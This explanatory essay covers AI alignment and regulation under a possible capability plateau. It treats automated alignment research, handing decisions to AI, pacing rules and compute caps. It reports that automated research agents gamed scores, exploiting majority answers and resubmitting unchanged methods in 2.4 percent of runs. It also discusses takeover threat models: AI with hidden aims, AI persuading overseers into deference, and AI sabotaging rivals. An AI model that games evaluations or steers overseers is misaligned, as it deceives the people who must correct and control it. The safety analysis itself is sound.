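Two experiments at Anthropic show that AI can make rapid progress on alignment problems that have a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

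The agents' methods were less successful in other settings. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found shortcuts, for example noticing that the most common answer to a question on the mathematics test was often correct, which let them score well without solving the intended problem.

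In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems that existing benchmarks measure, including deception and obeying harmful requests. Five agents at a time proposed training methods and tested them on small models for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten problems and still worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

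The researchers also collected ideas from 28 experienced people for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the comparison favoured the agents. People had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy measurements. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would on average be more than 2.5 standard errors above the true value.

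The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. One person working for eight hours cost $1,200. Training each method took only about half an hour on one chip, so 150 methods needed roughly 75 chip-hours. Experiments this small could continue through a severe chip shortage, though the failure on Sonnet 4 suggests they may not be enough.

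People still had to decide what to measure, and Wen and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck. The agents also needed supervision. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, including runs in which agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. If capabilities stopped improving today, AI could probably still repair many known failures cheaply, but it might not find failures that nobody has thought to measure.

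### Research that no benchmark can score

Much alignment research has no clear measure of success. For example, researchers may have to judge how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a superhuman one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that people judge such questions badly and that AI trained on their judgments will make the mistakes people are least likely to notice. AI could then produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without trying to deceive anyone.

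Combining the evidence is also difficult, because studies may share a false assumption. Suppose people think there is a 50 percent chance that a model secretly has dangerous aims, and they run ten studies to check. A safe model always passes, while a dangerous one has a 50 percent chance of passing each study. If the studies are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 20 percent chance of being false, in which case every model passes. Passing all ten then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 17 percent.

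Even if automated researchers produced thousands more studies of the same kind, that figure would barely change. To change it much, researchers would have to test the assumption these studies share or find a method that does not depend on it. A plateau gives them time to do this, but they could mistakenly think they had already done it because so many papers had been published.

In most sciences, repeated testing eventually corrects mistakes. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on this process, because an overoptimistic assessment might lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

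A plateau makes correction more feasible. In the research programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI helps assess the next, more capable one. With no stronger successor to approve, researchers can spend years trying to disprove their assessment of the current system. But time alone won't expose a system that misbehaves only when it expects to succeed.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first, because people can check much of it, and then using that work to improve methods for evaluating harder research. An explosion might force people to trust AI with conceptual questions before they had finished the first step. On a plateau, they could wait to do so until AI had given good answers to difficult questions that experts could eventually settle.

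### The AI 2040 roadmap

The alignment roadmap that accompanies the AI 2040 scenario is a detailed plan for reaching a handoff during an intelligence explosion. In the scenario itself, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The roadmap, by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, also plans for a harsher case without such a deal. It assumes that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors and is willing to slow down for several months. The company goes through four phases:

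1. **Preparation:** This phase lasts until AI speeds up the labour that goes into AI research about threefold.
2. **Mitigation:** AI is now capable enough for hidden bad aims to be a serious danger, and useful enough to speed up safety research greatly. The company works on both while capabilities keep rising.
3. **Pause:** The company stops raising general capabilities at roughly the minimum level needed for handoff. At that level, AI could take over both AI research and safety research if it were trustworthy enough. The company spends most of its lead on making it so.
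4. **Handoff:** AI takes charge, including of the response to outside threats. It needs some of the remaining lead to do this carefully.

Cotra's estimates of AI's contribution suggest that Anthropic may already have left the preparation phase. Greenblatt and Larsen say that even if a company follows the plan well, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome, because the company has so little time. They also expect real companies to behave less sensibly.

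If AI stalls below the minimum level for handoff, the roadmap never reaches its last phase. Companies could still improve particular skills that AI lacks, such as judgment on difficult conceptual questions. If AI stalls at about the minimum level, every developer is paused, so the responsible company doesn't have to use up its lead on a pause of its own. If AI stalls well above that level, the company has missed the recommended stopping point, but it could still hand over to an older, weaker model.

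### Which reasons for handoff remain?

The first reason for handoff is that people are too slow to manage an explosion. Suppose the safety research needed to manage it would take today's researchers 25 or 100 years. The required increase in speed depends on how much time they have:

| Time available | Speed-up needed for 25 years of work | Speed-up needed for 100 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100 times | 400 times |
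| 2 years | 12.5 times | 50 times |
| 10 years | 2.5 times | 10 times |

People who have to understand and check AI's work might manage a tenfold speed-up, but a hundredfold one would probably require them to stop checking most of it. During a ten-year plateau, they may therefore never have to choose between speed and checking. Human slowness would still matter in a cyberattack, or if AI made other technology advance ten times faster. But people could let AI block an attack within seconds without letting it decide a company's strategy.

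Competition is also a weaker reason to hand decisions to AI if capabilities plateau. In an explosion, a company that pauses for longer than its lead falls behind a rival that may be less careful. At a ceiling, a careless rival can catch up but cannot build a stronger system. It could still cause a catastrophe, but handing decisions to AI would do less to prevent one. The roadmap suggests that AI could protect the world by outracing rivals, sharing alignment methods, persuading governments to regulate, or sabotaging competitors. Outracing rivals is impossible at a ceiling, and people could share methods and support regulation without putting AI in charge.

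This reason could return suddenly if the plateau ended. The leader's rivals would probably have caught up by then, so the leader would no longer have the 1 to 12 months set aside in the roadmap for the pause and the early part of the handoff. Companies should therefore do the work of the pause during the plateau, even if they don't plan to hand decisions to AI.

The third reason is that risk grows with capability. Redwood Research recommends handing over to AI only slightly above the minimum capability needed, because more capable systems are harder to check and more likely to have hidden bad aims. In an explosion, people who wait too long may have to hand over to a more dangerous system. On a plateau, they can wait and gather better evidence about the same system. The risk from greater capability is then no longer a reason to hand over quickly, but it is still a reason to choose the least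 capable system that can do the job.

### Handing over without deciding to

Without a deadline, people might hand decisions to AI gradually, without ever clearly deciding to. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) separates two changes that could happen years apart. A trust handoff happens when AI becomes able to overpower people if it tries, so they must trust it not to. A decision handoff happens when AI makes the important choices in practice, even if people still formally approve them.

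Kokotajlo compares a decision handoff to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but to predict whether the kingdom will go to war, you would study the vizier. In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, a human committee formally supervises superintelligent AI. Whenever the committee objects to a proposal, the AI patiently persuades it that it was wrong, and eventually the committee stops objecting. If AI plateaus, ten years of good advice could have the same effect on a government, even if the AI were far less capable.

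One commenter on Kokotajlo's post points out that a president who makes every decision personally but relies on AI briefings may have handed over much of the power. Another objects that "trust handoff" is too vague, because a company's employees could destroy it by all acting together, yet nobody would normally say its shareholders had handed over control. The useful questions are how many independent systems would have to cooperate against people, and whether people could still manage without them. Many copies of one model provide much less protection than employees with different interests.

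Suppose a government makes 100 kinds of decision and lets AI take over one more each month, always after a successful trial. AI would make all of them after a little over eight years, even though nobody had proposed handing over all of them. The trials could also miss the main danger, because an AI that controls security, official records and purchasing together has powers that none of the trials tested.

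Kokotajlo expects leaders to trust AI too early and then keep humans in the loop after those humans have stopped being useful. A plateau could make both mistakes last longer. Governments and companies could reduce the danger by setting limits in advance on the combined power they give AI and regularly practising important work without it. They could also make each delegation expire unless somebody renewed it.

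### Handing over anyway

Some people favour a handoff even if there is no emergency. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that AI could be more virtuous than people, better at difficult decisions and much faster. Only the speed advantage depends heavily on an explosion. People might also waste most of the future's potential, slowly or quickly, by getting moral questions wrong.

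Bentham's Bulldog would hand most decisions to AI only after seeing strong evidence that it has no hidden bad aims. The AI should also have stable preferences, reason well about ethics, change its moral views when it has good reason, and have already succeeded at less important decisions, such as how to run a company. A plateau would give people more time to check these conditions. But Bentham's Bulldog also thinks AI should be immensely more intelligent than people before it makes most decisions, so a plateau below that level might rule out a full handoff.

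Whether to wait also depends on how dangerous the world is under human control. Suppose a handoff today has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and ten more years of research would halve that. Suppose also that a successful handoff would remove all other catastrophic risks:

| Yearly risk of catastrophe while people stay in charge | Total risk if they hand over now | Total risk if they wait ten years |
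|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10% | 6.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 14.1% |

Waiting is safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second. New weapons could therefore justify an earlier handoff, even on a plateau. If the research made little progress, waiting would be worse in both cases.

### Keeping people in charge

The simplest argument for keeping human authority is that people can hand over power later but may not be able to take it back. Bentham's Bulldog compares handoff to representative democracy, where voters also let others decide for them. But voters can remove their representatives at the next election, while they might have no way to remove AI that ran the courts and the army.

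Even honest and obedient AI might be a bad ruler. *Types of Handoff to AIs* compares handing decisions to AI with a charity board hiring a chief executive, who may be completely trustworthy but want to take the charity in a direction the board would regret. Bentham's Bulldog would rather let AI work out what is right, even if its conclusions differ greatly from present values. But people might be unable to tell a moral discovery from a mistake in training. Asking professional philosophers, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests, would help only where they could recognise a better argument.

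Keeping people in charge also has drawbacks. If they approve decisions they don't understand, they slow AI down without exercising real authority. Carlsmith also thinks AI systems may well be moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for their own sake. In that case, decades of strict human control could wrong an enormous number of them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving such systems political rights, which could eventually let them outvote people.

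Greenblatt and Stastny describe partial deference, in which people rely on AI for some tasks and keep others for themselves. Even after a full handoff, they want people to settle long-term questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. If AI capabilities plateau, people could let AI make the decisions they can check or reverse, but they should keep command of armed forces, the power to shut AI down and the decision to train a stronger successor. Without an urgent outside threat, partial deference is a better default than a full handoff, because people can gather more evidence about the same systems each year.

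This division of authority would be hardest to maintain if capabilities started rising quickly again. People would then have to hand decisions to AI, try to supervise much faster development, or stop training stronger systems. Stopping would protect them only if their rivals stopped too.

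## Regulation under compute-limited and software-driven growth

A developer that stops training stronger systems still has to worry about rivals that continue, so most proposals for slowing AI rely on rules that bind everyone. The rules that can work depend on what drives AI progress. Governments can count chips and restrict their sale, but better algorithms are harder to control because people can memorize them and take them elsewhere.

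### When progress depends on chips

If AI improves mainly because developers add computing power, governments can slow it by controlling chips. Export controls limit which countries can buy the most advanced chips, and tracking shows where they go after the sale. Training thresholds put extra duties on developers whose models take more than a set number of calculations to train. The threshold is 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53.

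Export controls work slowly because a country keeps the chips it already has. If a country's stock had been growing 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, and then stopped growing, the country would have 30 percent of the chips it would otherwise have had after one year, and 9 percent after two. A software explosion could be over by then. Export controls matter much more if progress keeps depending on chips for many years.

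Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. More chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, and more AI workers in the economy or the armed forces. If λ is 0.6, as in the earlier examples, nine times the research effort makes progress about 3.7 times as fast, so the US could slow down for a while without falling behind. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the US could not. If four American companies each had a quarter of the US total, each would have only 2.25 times as much compute as a pooled Chinese project. The advantage could also shrink if export controls failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports three bills to strengthen chip controls, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in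 *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

As long as capability depends on training compute, a fixed compute threshold continues to cover the most capable models. As chips get cheaper, it also covers more developers each year, which is useful on a plateau, when dangerous capabilities spread to developers behind the leaders.

### When software keeps improving

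Training-compute thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve. Tadepalli estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below both the Californian and European thresholds.

A software explosion would be far worse for such rules. In the earlier example with returns of 1.2, software doubles 22 times in the first year, which is about 11 doublings of training efficiency on Forethought's conversion. The same capability would then take about 5 × 10²² calculations, roughly a sixth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to know how good the leaders' secret algorithms were. The lower threshold would also cover harmless models from developers still using old algorithms.

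Running a model for longer can also make it more capable, but thresholds that count only training don't include those calculations. By Karnofsky's estimate, a million copies working at human speed would use about 2.6 × 10²⁶ calculations in a month, more than twice California's threshold. If progress plateaued, developers would have good reason to spend money on running models for longer, since training bigger ones would no longer help much.

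Regulators can instead test what a system can do, but the result depends on how much computing power the test allows. Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature scheme cost about $100,000 to find. A test that stopped after $100 of computing would probably have missed it. Regulators would need to test at the largest budget a serious attacker could afford, and to repeat the tests as computing prices fell, even if the model hadn't changed.

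### Triggers for automated research

If software can improve quickly on existing chips, rules have to cover research inside AI companies, and such rules barely exist. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown, not an immediate one, because competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

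Companies have set some triggers for themselves. The first trigger in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is a model that helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. The second is fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be models improving by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and continuing at that pace for several months.

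A trigger based on the speed of progress could fail if progress plateaus. In the worked example, a rule that applied only during rapid progress would lapse within 16 months, even though the company's systems would be far more dangerous than when the rule took effect. A trigger based on the systems' abilities would still apply. Companies therefore need speed triggers to decide when to slow research, and ability triggers to decide how carefully to guard the systems they already have.

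Both kinds depend on the company's willingness to act. Anthropic kept developing AI after its July models had, in METR's view, plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold did not commit Anthropic to stopping, but this case shows why many people want governments to set the limits.

### Capping the computing power for research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), of the AI Futures Project, propose that each company cap the share of its computing power that goes to making AI more capable. The company would log every job on its chips and classify it by purpose, and an independent auditor would check the results. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research, 19 percent for customers, and 4 percent for safety and other research that does not raise capabilities. They estimate that capping capability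 research at 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Cutting research's share of the company's computing power from 64 to 15 percent reduces research computing about 4.3-fold. If the company's stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, research would regain its original computing power after about 15 months. Better software would also let the same chips do more research. A fixed percentage cap therefore slows progress only temporarily, and Larsen and Dean want governments to use the extra year to negotiate something more durable.

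The cap would slow research for much longer if compute already limited growth. If the supply of chips stopped growing, research would stay at less than a quarter of its former computing power until the company found more efficient methods. This could delay progress by years, which may be more than the cap's supporters intend, so the percentage would have to change with conditions.

Auditors would also have to decide which work counts. A better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning might help both safety and capability, and Larsen and Dean count all such work as capability research. They admit they can't define the boundary precisely. But nearly every other limit on research needs similar records, as Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. For instance, a company forbidden by law to use its newest model for research could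 still do so on unmonitored chips.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei had called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. In November he followed it with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for US legislation:

- **Risk assessments:** Companies would assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
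- **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the model too.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- **A speed limit:** Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones, and an agency could make the wait much longer.
- **Pacing the frontier:** The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

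Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks that a pause is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes the speed limit instead of an outright ban on recursive self-improvement. AI companies have long used AI for small jobs such as filtering data, and an AI might one day build its successor without any human involvement. Lawmakers would have to draw a line between these extremes, and a waiting period is easier to define than a degree of automation.

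A waiting period slows research more when AI is improving quickly. Suppose the amount of research that a company's best AI can do on the same chips doubles at a steady rate. The table shows how much AI labour would remain if the company always had to use an older model:

| Time for AI research labour to double | Left with a 14-day wait | Left with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 72% | 25% |
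| 3 months | 90% | 63% |
| 3 years | 99% | 96% |

The rule would therefore slow progress greatly during an explosion but impose almost no burden on a plateau, which makes it attractive when nobody knows which is coming. It would also slow a software explosion without anyone having to measure the quality of the algorithms.

Companies could try to avoid the wait by releasing many improvements, each too small to count as a significantly more capable model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes applying the rule to any model substantially better than the last one to complete its wait, so small improvements would add up. The company would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor and could use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue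 during the wait, partly because banning it would let better algorithms accumulate and then cause a jump in capability when the ban ended.

### Why six weeks became two or three days

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.

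The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that Anthropic's people and AI systems can keep looking for better algorithms during the delay and use them when the run starts. The model should then arrive later but be better than it would have been in November. The delay also happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to every new generation of models.

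The estimate would be very different if progress came mainly from larger training runs, because delaying the next run by six weeks would then delay capabilities by nearly six weeks. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress in which research matters a great deal, and Lifland thinks the number is slightly too low. It also leaves out some benefits of the delay. Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, which could be worthwhile even if the next model arrived on the original date.

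The same modelling suggests that waiting periods achieve more, though less than many supporters hope:

| Wait before using each new model for research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that these medians are very uncertain, and the estimate for the longer wait assumes a generous version of the rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar results, including a 37-day delay to superintelligence from a 14-day wait. But it uses the same model of AI progress, so the agreement is not independent evidence. The delays are modest because research continues with the previous AI model, which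 is only slightly worse.

Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a critic who wants AI development to stop, calls the 14-day wait badly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, for which the waits would total 84 days at most. A longer wait would help more, and so would a cap on the compute used for AI R&D. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favour combining a cap with a wait if politics allows, since a cap slows research at once and a wait does more in the long run.

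### Bans on superintelligence and self-improvement

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). Casar has also proposed a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

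If AI plateaued below superintelligence, a ban on superintelligence alone would have no effect until growth resumed. It could still be a valuable safeguard for that point if inspectors could detect violations in time. The clause on precursors would have most of the practical effect, because it might cover systems that companies already sell. It would then act more like a ban on existing products than a limit on future ones, and its downsides would be much greater.

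A ban on AI self-improvement would slow a software explosion, but developers limited by compute could keep building stronger AI by buying more chips. The ban would also be hard to enforce against companies whose AI already writes most of their code. Courts would have to decide how much human involvement makes an improvement legal, and a company could employ people to approve work they did not understand.

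### Plan A as an imposed plateau

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project recommends a more elaborate halt. It presents the scenario as a goal for governments, not a forecast. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they slow research, require more openness from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries.

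Under Plan A, the two governments deliberately hold back better algorithms, so most of the remaining progress comes from more computing power. That makes progress easier to see and control, because each side can count the other's data centres and estimate what they can do, but can't be sure what the other's researchers have thought of. The plan also calls for researchers to publish their ideas, so that outsiders can judge the risks and no company gains a secret lead.

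One critic, commenting on the announcement, argues that this openness defeats the plan. Researchers might find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and limits on giant data centres would not stop anyone from using it. The critic would restrict who may learn about advanced AI research and punish people who spread it, much as governments restrict knowledge of nuclear weapons. Another commenter replies that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, which would make such a discovery by a small laboratory unlikely. That estimate comes from a period when the leading companies had plenty of large-scale computing, so it is weak evidence about what people might invent without it.

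If only the American and Chinese governments knew of the efficient algorithm, either could break the agreement by running it on hidden chips. Restricting publication would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. One of the scenario's authors says he is open to stricter controls if governments can reduce these drawbacks.

The opposite approach, which one supporter of the project calls "Plan A*", would let algorithms improve but severely restrict the supply of chips. The supporter thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years. Each plan creates a different danger if the agreement fails. Under Plan A, the world would have many more chips on which to run a new algorithm. Even if the stock only doubled every two years, it would be 32 times as large after ten years. Under Plan A*, the world would have better algorithms but too few legal chips to use them fully, so anyone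 who secretly built a data centre could gain a great deal.

If AI progress stalled anyway, the value of Plan A would depend on the cause. If researchers ran out of better algorithms, the limits on software would hold back little progress, but the growing supply of chips might restart it. If the world ran out of power or money for chips, governments could not steer progress towards compute. Algorithms would then be the main remaining source of progress and the hardest to control, so the plan might need to focus on research, with less emphasis on data centres.

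An agreement between the two governments would still add protection during a natural stall. A stall ends when somebody finds a way round it, perhaps in secret. Under an agreement, inspectors could give warning of this, and the governments could have decided in advance what to do. An agreement might also be easier to negotiate during a stall, because neither side would be giving up progress it expected to make soon. But each side would have less reason to accept intrusive inspections, and each might hope to be the one that ended the stall.

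The disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project is partly about how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, much longer than the US lead over China, and so wants an immediate pause followed by an attempt at an international agreement. Amodei hopes to make the risks very small with less coordination. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that even rules that apply only in the United States would slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. On a plateau, though, that effect fades as Chinese companies catch up with American models that have stopped improving.

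### Rules that work better with time

Many ordinary kinds of regulation, such as incident reporting, are too slow for an explosion but well suited to a plateau. Suppose ten companies each have one serious near miss a year. A shared register would collect 50 cases in five years, while each company alone would have only five. In an explosion lasting five months, the register would collect about four, all from systems already going out of use. Sharing across borders would help too, and Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to establish an incident hotline with China.

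Liability also takes time to work, because a lawsuit might last three years. It could change how companies treat a model they still sell, but would come too late for one they had replaced six times. Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety law. He and Mowshowitz agree that liability is not enough on its own. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough about the largest risks.

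Embedded evaluators are useful on either path. In an explosion, they might be the only outsiders who knew what a company's newest systems could do. On a plateau, they would have years to learn where a company's records were weak and which employees to ask. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI has agreements with four outside organisations. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

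These arrangements are voluntary, and a company could end them after a bad report. A law would prevent that, but evaluators who spent ten years in one office might still become too friendly with the people they judged. Bank regulators rotate their examiners partly for this reason, and AI evaluators should rotate too during a long plateau.

### Limiting what AI may do

Regulators can also restrict the use of AI without restricting its ability. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) tested this idea by simulating agents that look for improvements by trying one hypothesis at a time. A superintelligent agent picks the best hypothesis 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random, while an ordinary agent picks the best only 10 percent of the time. Each test takes both agents the same amount of time.

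In a purely digital setting, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times sooner. When some steps required slow outside approval, its advantage fell to 2.8 times. It wastes little time on bad ideas, so waiting for approval takes up a larger share of its total time. Experiments in the physical world slowed every agent much more, since each test took 100 times as long.

The simulation assumes that an agent cannot deceive the person who approves its request or break into the approval system. A system far above human level might do either, so the result is more relevant to a plateau where AI is fast and capable but still has to work through other people's institutions. Approvals could then cover orders for dangerous DNA, large money transfers and changes to a power grid, whichever model made the request. They would remain useful after followers catch up with the leader, because they don't depend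 on controlling who has the model.

Some of these limits already exist. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that regulation, such as the supervision of medical devices in the United States, already slows AI in high-risk uses. It counters with the example of an influential website that had just released an untested update. Each view is right about some industries. A plateau would give legislators time to find the industries where nobody checks AI before it makes important decisions, and to require approval there first.

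Adaptation also includes policies for jobs and markets. Retraining takes years, and during an explosion AI might be able to do a worker's new job before the worker had finished training for it. On a plateau, governments could see which jobs AI still did badly and train people for them. They could also gradually introduce new taxes or shares in AI companies, while workers still had the bargaining power to demand them.

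A plateau would also change competition policy. In an explosion, governments might want the leading companies to agree to slow down together, which could break competition law unless they were exempt. On a plateau, that exemption would be harder to justify and easier to abuse, since companies could use it to keep prices high. A company that no longer has a better model may still dominate because it controls the chips and its customers can't easily switch suppliers, so regulators should pay more attention to both.

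### Capture, lost benefits and fading urgency

Companies may support regulation because it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. If the rules cost $20 million a year to follow, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half.

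The details of these proposals matter more than Amodei's motives. A waiting period burdens the leader most, because only the leader has a significantly better model to hold back. A cap on the share of computing power used for research is more suspect, because a new company with no customers could hardly comply, so the cap would need an exemption for small companies. On a plateau, the risk of regulatory capture grows as falling costs let small developers build models covered by rules written for large companies. Legislators could respond by tying the most expensive duties to a company's size and cheaper ones, such as incident reporting, to a model's abilities.

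Capture could also mean that weak federal rules replace stronger state ones. A bipartisan House draft would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. An entire intelligence explosion could happen within those three years, whereas on a plateau states could resume their work afterwards with much less lost. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum in most areas and let states go further.

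Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and people would die during any delay. But limits on research need not reduce what people can do with existing AI. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers' share of computing power rises from 19 to 51 percent when the company cuts capability research, so patients and scientists might get more use out of existing models.

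*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the trade-off for a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers may lose. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving computing power from customers to early safety research lowers it to 51 percent in the model, and a 25 percent chance falls to 14 percent. These figures depend on guesses about how much safety research achieves. More generally, whether the chips should come from customers or from capability research depends on how much customers would gain from finishing the capability research. On a plateau they would gain little, so companies should take chips from that research before taking them from customers.

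A plateau would give slow political institutions more time to regulate AI, but it would also make regulation seem less urgent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares these institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Legislators who had heard warnings of an explosion for years might conclude that the danger had passed and lose the fear that would have made them act.

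The best approach is to pass rules that impose little burden while AI is stalled and become stricter if it speeds up. Waiting periods do this automatically, and triggers for automated research can too if someone outside the company checks them. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows how pacing would operate, and that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if better designs are not ready. Auditors could practise during a plateau, when a misclassification or a missed deadline would do much less damage than during an explosion.

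## Dividing effort when the growth path is unknown

Safety researchers, funders and governments have to choose what to work on before anyone knows whether AI self-improvement will explode or stall. Preparing mainly for the likelier path can be a mistake, because an extra researcher may achieve far more by preparing for the less likely one.

### Which path needs help more?

In a note for the research group Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that safety research should prepare for a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in months, weeks or days. A slow takeoff would last years or decades, so researchers could study the dangerous systems themselves, which might make their work several times more valuable. Public concern might also bring in hundreds of times as much work as before. A fast takeoff would leave little time to add to earlier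 work, so each extra piece of early work should make more difference.

The note applies this advice only to direct technical work, because strategic choices can change how likely a fast takeoff is. People who plan as if one were certain may help cause it. The note's example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. It would be hard to understand, which would be bad in a fast takeoff. But it might also struggle to improve itself for the same reason, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Anyone who assumed a fast takeoff would miss that advantage.

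*Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* recommends concentrating on problems that companies won't solve by default, but this advice applies only to a slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, people worried about catastrophe do most of the alignment research, so they should just try to solve alignment. In a slow one, many more researchers will eventually work on it at AI companies, so choosing the best project requires predicting what they will neglect.

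A commenter on the Global Priorities Project note asks whether extra work would achieve anything if a fast takeoff were nearly hopeless. If alignment needed a thousand researchers, going from 50 to 60 would not help. The reply is that this should change the advice only modestly, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. When the difficulty could be almost anything, each doubling of effort adds a roughly similar chance of success, and doubling a small effort takes few extra researchers.

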